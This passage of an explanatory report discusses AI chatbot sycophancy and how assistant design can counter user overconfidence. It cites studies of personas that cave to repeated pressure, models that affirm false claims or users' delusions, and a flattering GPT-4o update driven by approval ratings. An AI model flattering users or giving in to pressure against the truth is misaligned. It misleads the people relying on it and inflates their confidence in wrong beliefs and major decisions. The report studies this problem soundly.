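Users can also practise on similar questions whose answers are known. Ma and colleagues' feedback group did this and was better calibrated on the next 20 predictions, which it made without feedback. But the new cases were the same kind as the practice cases. Because of the hard-easy effect, a correction learned from an easy quiz could make someone's confidence in a difficult decision less accurate.

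People can sometimes turn a belief that is too vague to check into a testable prediction. For example, someone who believes "my business idea is good" could predict that "at least 10 of the 100 people I write to will place an order by the end of March." The prediction covers only part of the original belief, so the person should choose one whose failure would change their mind.

A person can also check herself for overconfidence without learning the truth, just as researchers can check a group split between opposite claims. Suppose she discusses with a chatbot whether a new bypass will reduce traffic in her town, and ends up 75% sure that it will. A month later, she tells the chatbot she suspects it won't, and ends up 65% sure of that. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so her accuracy is 50%. Her average confidence is 70%, so she is overconfident by 20 points. If her two figures had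 added up to 100%, she would have passed this test, but she could still have been very sure of the wrong claim.

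## How should the assistant itself behave, and will users accept it?

Few people will have the discipline to write down answers and check them later for every question they ask a chatbot. Developers can spare them some of this effort by changing how the assistant replies. The assistant could hold to its answer when a user objects, express uncertainty, present the other side or ask questions before it helps. Ideally, this would lower people's confidence in their wrong answers without changing their confidence in their right ones.

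### An assistant that doesn't give in

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told the objective persona to put accuracy before agreement, point out errors directly, and change its position only for a genuine reason. The default persona had no added instructions. The mildly sycophantic persona led with agreement and raised concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic one never contradicted the user.

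Naveed and Fain first ran published tests on the personas. In one, a simulated user states a view about research on language technology, and the model chooses between two answers. A model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. The objective persona matched it 54.8% of the time, the default 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 89.5%. The table shows results from some of the other tests, followed by two results from conversations with real people.

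| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the user's framing of a situation | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Sided with both parties when each described the same quarrel | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Accuracy on neutral questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after repeated pressure to give another answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
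| Real discussions in which the user's opinion became stronger | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Real discussions in which the user's confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

The personas did equally well on neutral questions, so the instructions hardly affected the model's ability to answer. The instructions mattered once a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer.

This affects how much a user can learn by arguing with an assistant until it agrees. Suppose she is 60% sure of her answer, the assistant always ends up agreeing when she is right, and every wrong final answer in the pressure test was the one the user wanted. Agreement from the objective persona would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.181, or 5.5, and would justify raising her confidence to 89%. Agreement from the default persona would justify 79%, and agreement from the strongly sycophantic one 62%.

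*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which seven other models gave in much less often than in Naveed and Fain's pressure test. When users kept repeating a false statement, the models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. Much of the difference may come from the statements used, since a claim that a square has five sides is easier to reject than the popular misconceptions in Naveed and Fain's test.

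Naveed and Fain then had 200 people in the United States discuss three proposals with one of the personas: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Before and after each discussion, participants rated their agreement with the proposal and their confidence in their opinion.

Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between personas. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so part of the rise may have come from spending a few minutes on the subject. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the default. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 21 discussions against 5.

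The difference between those two personas was statistically significant (p = 0.0065 after adjustment for comparing several pairs). But the overall test for differences among the four personas just missed the usual significance threshold after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they examined (p = 0.056). The strongly sycophantic persona also complicates any simple explanation, because it never challenged anybody, yet confidence fell more often with it than with the default. Some users may have found its agreement unconvincing, or the difference may be due to chance.

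The experiment also cannot show whether the objective persona lowered confidence that was too high. None of the three proposals has a correct answer, and the people who became less sure may have had good reasons for their views.

Bo and colleagues' less sycophantic chatbot corrected students' wrong beliefs without making them doubt their correct ones, but it had advance information about their misconceptions. An ordinary assistant has to work out which beliefs are mistaken.

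### Admitting doubt

An assistant can also make users less sure by expressing doubt about its own answers. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and a user is 85% confident in every answer. A warning under each answer might lower her confidence to 70% in each one. Suppose the assistant instead hedges on only 25 answers, of which 18 are wrong and 7 are right. If she has learned how often its hedged and unhedged answers are right, she will be 28% confident in the hedged answers and 84% confident in the rest.

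| The assistant expresses doubt about | Reader's confidence | Overconfidence | Sensitivity | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 85% | 15 points | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Every answer | 70% | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 18 wrong answers and 7 right ones | 28% or 84% | 0 points | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Both the general warning and selective hedging remove her overconfidence, but only selective hedging shows her which answers to check. The example is plausible, since a sensitivity of 0.75 is about what Steyvers and colleagues measured for the internal confidence of older models. Readers in their study also became less confident when an answer contained a phrase such as "I am not sure".

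Real warnings don't necessarily lower confidence. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings for people who look up health information with language models. The warnings lowered every measure of trust in the models but did not significantly change people's confidence in their decisions about when to use one, which averaged 3.85 out of 5 with a warning and 3.97 without.

These results are compatible because someone who reads a warning and decides not to ask a chatbot about drug doses can trust it less and still be very sure that her decision is right. The experiment measured confidence in decisions about relying on AI, not in medical beliefs, so it can't show whether warnings help people doubt wrong answers.

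Where an assistant displays its uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertain tokens (the words or word fragments a model builds text from), marking uncertain relations within the answer, and giving one rating for the whole answer. The paper reports that marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Perhaps readers took the unmarked words as confirmed.

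The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their final answers. That is useful if they were overconfident, but a lower average doesn't show that they doubted wrong answers more than right ones. People who saw uncertain relations marked also clicked on fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the AI's uncertainty markings instead of checking other sources, which is risky if the markings are wrong.

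Stating the AI's confidence as a percentage is more precise than using a phrase, but it may not help people judge themselves. Percentages did not significantly improve calibration or accuracy in Ma and colleagues' experiment, and they may have made most people's calibration worse in Li and colleagues' experiment. Even a perfectly accurate percentage describes the AI's answer, and users can mistake it for information about their own answer.

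Sources let users check an answer for themselves. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust even when they support the answer poorly. In the experiment on conversational chatbots that McVerry describes, the researchers also concluded that giving users ways to verify an answer may restore some scepticism.

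It is less clear whether more scepticism changes people's confidence. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but they relied on it about as much and were about as confident. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Some participants also had too little time to edit the AI's text much, so they may have had doubts they didn't act on.

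An assistant that has no good answer can decline to give one. The film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test this, but an assistant that replied "I don't know" would have given people no false answer to adopt. It would have to decline selectively, since an assistant that avoids every difficult question is of little use.

### Arguing the other side

An assistant could also respond to every opinion with the best case against it. This would counter the one-sided selection of facts that made people's views more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment. But an assistant that criticizes every opinion regardless of merit gives users no better sense of whether they are right than one that praises every opinion.

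The opposite of the sycophantic adviser is one that, in 90% of cases, disagrees with the user whether or not she is right. In the other 10%, it judges independently and is right 80% of the time. It therefore disagrees with probability 0.92 if she is right and 0.98 if she is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.94, so its disagreement should lower her confidence only from 60% to 58.5%. If she believes it always judges independently, her confidence will fall to 27%, even if she is right.

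People do seem to make this mistake. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots lowered people's certainty even though they disagreed with everyone, and the assistants in Jones and colleagues' quizzes often talked people out of correct answers.

A better assistant would give the strongest considerations on each side and say which side it finds more convincing. In Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment, more opposing considerations were associated with more convergence, though that doesn't prove the considerations made people more accurate.

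People may also accept a balanced chatbot more readily than one that opposes them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that reinforced people's opinions, opposed them or took a balanced position. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. Participants tended to praise the opposing chatbot's reasoning and logical arguments, even though they trusted it least on average. Dolan (2026) reports in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* that people with strong conspiracy beliefs also tend to respond well to news chatbots that give balanced viewpoints.

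A second model could present the side the first leaves out, so that the first does not have to argue against itself. In *More Isn't Always Better*, disagreement between AI advisers lowered people's confidence, which makes sense if disagreement is a sign that a question is hard. The second opinion is only useful if the other model gives it without seeing the user's opinion or the first model's answer.

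### Asking instead of answering

Assistants can ask users what they think, or make them explain an idea before giving more help. In Eleftheriou and colleagues' small study, having to explain a concept seemed to help people judge more accurately how much they had learned.

Questions and delays make a chatbot more work to use. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people wrote with a conventional chatbot and with six designs that made AI text harder to get or use. Some designs required users to contribute something first, some limited access to the generated text, and others changed the form of the output. All six increased workload and task time. They also gave people a stronger sense that the writing was their own, but improved their memory of it only in some cases.

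The study didn't measure whether people judged their work accurately. A greater sense of ownership could be justified, since users did contribute more, but it could also make them surer of mistakes they had taken from the AI. The same obstacle made some participants more involved but got in the way of what others were trying to do. An assistant might therefore do better to ask questions before an important decision than to interrupt someone who needs a quick reply.

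### Do people want an assistant that disagrees?

Naveed and Fain's objective persona stayed accurate under pressure, but users rated it lower than the default persona. It scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. For respect, it scored 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic persona. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one persona. Those who used the objective persona added more words, but their final emails were no better.

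Hall and Hart (2026) found a similar conflict, according to Lee's (2026) Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). In their study, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem of their own with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular default model. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thoughts in more depth.

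The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on enjoyment and on how much thought people put into their messages. Hall and Hart interpret the longer, more detailed messages as a sign of greater mental effort. That is plausible, although people also write more when they are defending themselves. As Lee points out, the experiment didn't test whether anybody made a better decision, and it covered only one conversation.

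Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then choose which one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the rest were split fairly evenly between the other two.

The reasons people gave for choosing the sycophantic assistant suggest that they weren't looking for better advice. They were more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice the most objective. People may prefer an assistant even when they know it is less objective.

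Such preferences can make assistants sycophantic, because companies train models partly on which answers people like. Lee describes 2023 Anthropic research in which people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, more often chose answers that matched the user's views and sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Cheng and colleagues also found that participants preferred flattering replies, and they describe "perverse incentives" for sycophancy to persist.

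But people who prefer flattery to criticism don't necessarily want more flattery than they already get. Neither of Naveed and Fain's sycophantic personas was rated significantly higher than the default, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra sycophancy. In a survey cited in *Designed to Agree*, users even said they wanted more challenge and correction. People may mean this and still give a lower rating to an assistant that has just corrected them.

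These findings are consistent if satisfaction rises with agreeableness up to about the level of today's default assistants and then levels off. Companies would then gain little by adding flattery but could lose users by removing it. User preference would help explain why assistants are sycophantic without implying that they will become more so. Ibrahim and colleagues' result is also consistent with this if their neutral version was less agreeable than ordinary assistants. Tastes also differ, and TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* describes some users who love the flattery and others who set their chatbots to be more direct.

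People may have disliked the objective persona's manner more than its independence. It was instructed not only to correct mistakes but also to "skip unnecessary praise" and keep its replies brief. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments offer some hope that an assistant can be both pleasant and honest. A warm tone did not make people judge their own behaviour more kindly, but it moderately affected their moral trust in the AI, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A company could therefore keep the warm tone and change only what the assistant says. Nobody has yet shown that users would still approve, and some may want agreement as well as kindness.

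### What developers have changed

The best-documented correction of a sycophantic assistant is OpenAI's reversal of its 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which had made the model noticeably more flattering. The company began the reversal three days later. According to Lee, OpenAI explained that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. The ratings tended to favour agreeable answers, and adding them weakened an existing signal that had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations might make the problem worse.

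That episode supports the idea that approval can drive sycophancy, but it also shows that companies can choose how much weight to give approval. According to a University of Cincinnati statement reported in TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), AI companies have since made substantial changes to reduce sycophancy. The university's researchers had worked on a study in which chatbots gave in to obvious falsehoods after several rounds of pressure.

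Measured progress is less clear. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, still matched users' stated views in 72% to 80% of cases on Naveed and Fain's three tests of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no significant trend among models released since 2024. Both results come from short exchanges. Researchers from Penn State and MIT found that in long conversations, stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with her or mirror her views. An assistant that does well in a short test may therefore still flatter a regular user.

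Some changes are technically simple. Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight AI models and users with delusional beliefs. Lee reports that telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%, and that having the models also check their replies before sending them increased the reduction to 77%. No real people took part, so the effect on people's confidence is unknown.

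Lee proposes that companies let users set how much an assistant disagrees with them, and make it less agreeable by default when users discuss important decisions. A 2026 South Korean survey suggests such conversations are common. Of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of those had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. A default would matter more than an optional setting, because the people who most need disagreement may be the least likely to switch it on.

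Companies could also wait to ask for a rating until users have seen how the advice turned out. Users often can't tell whether advice is good right after a conversation, so a rating given then mostly reflects how pleasant the conversation was. A later rating could reward the assistant for having been right.
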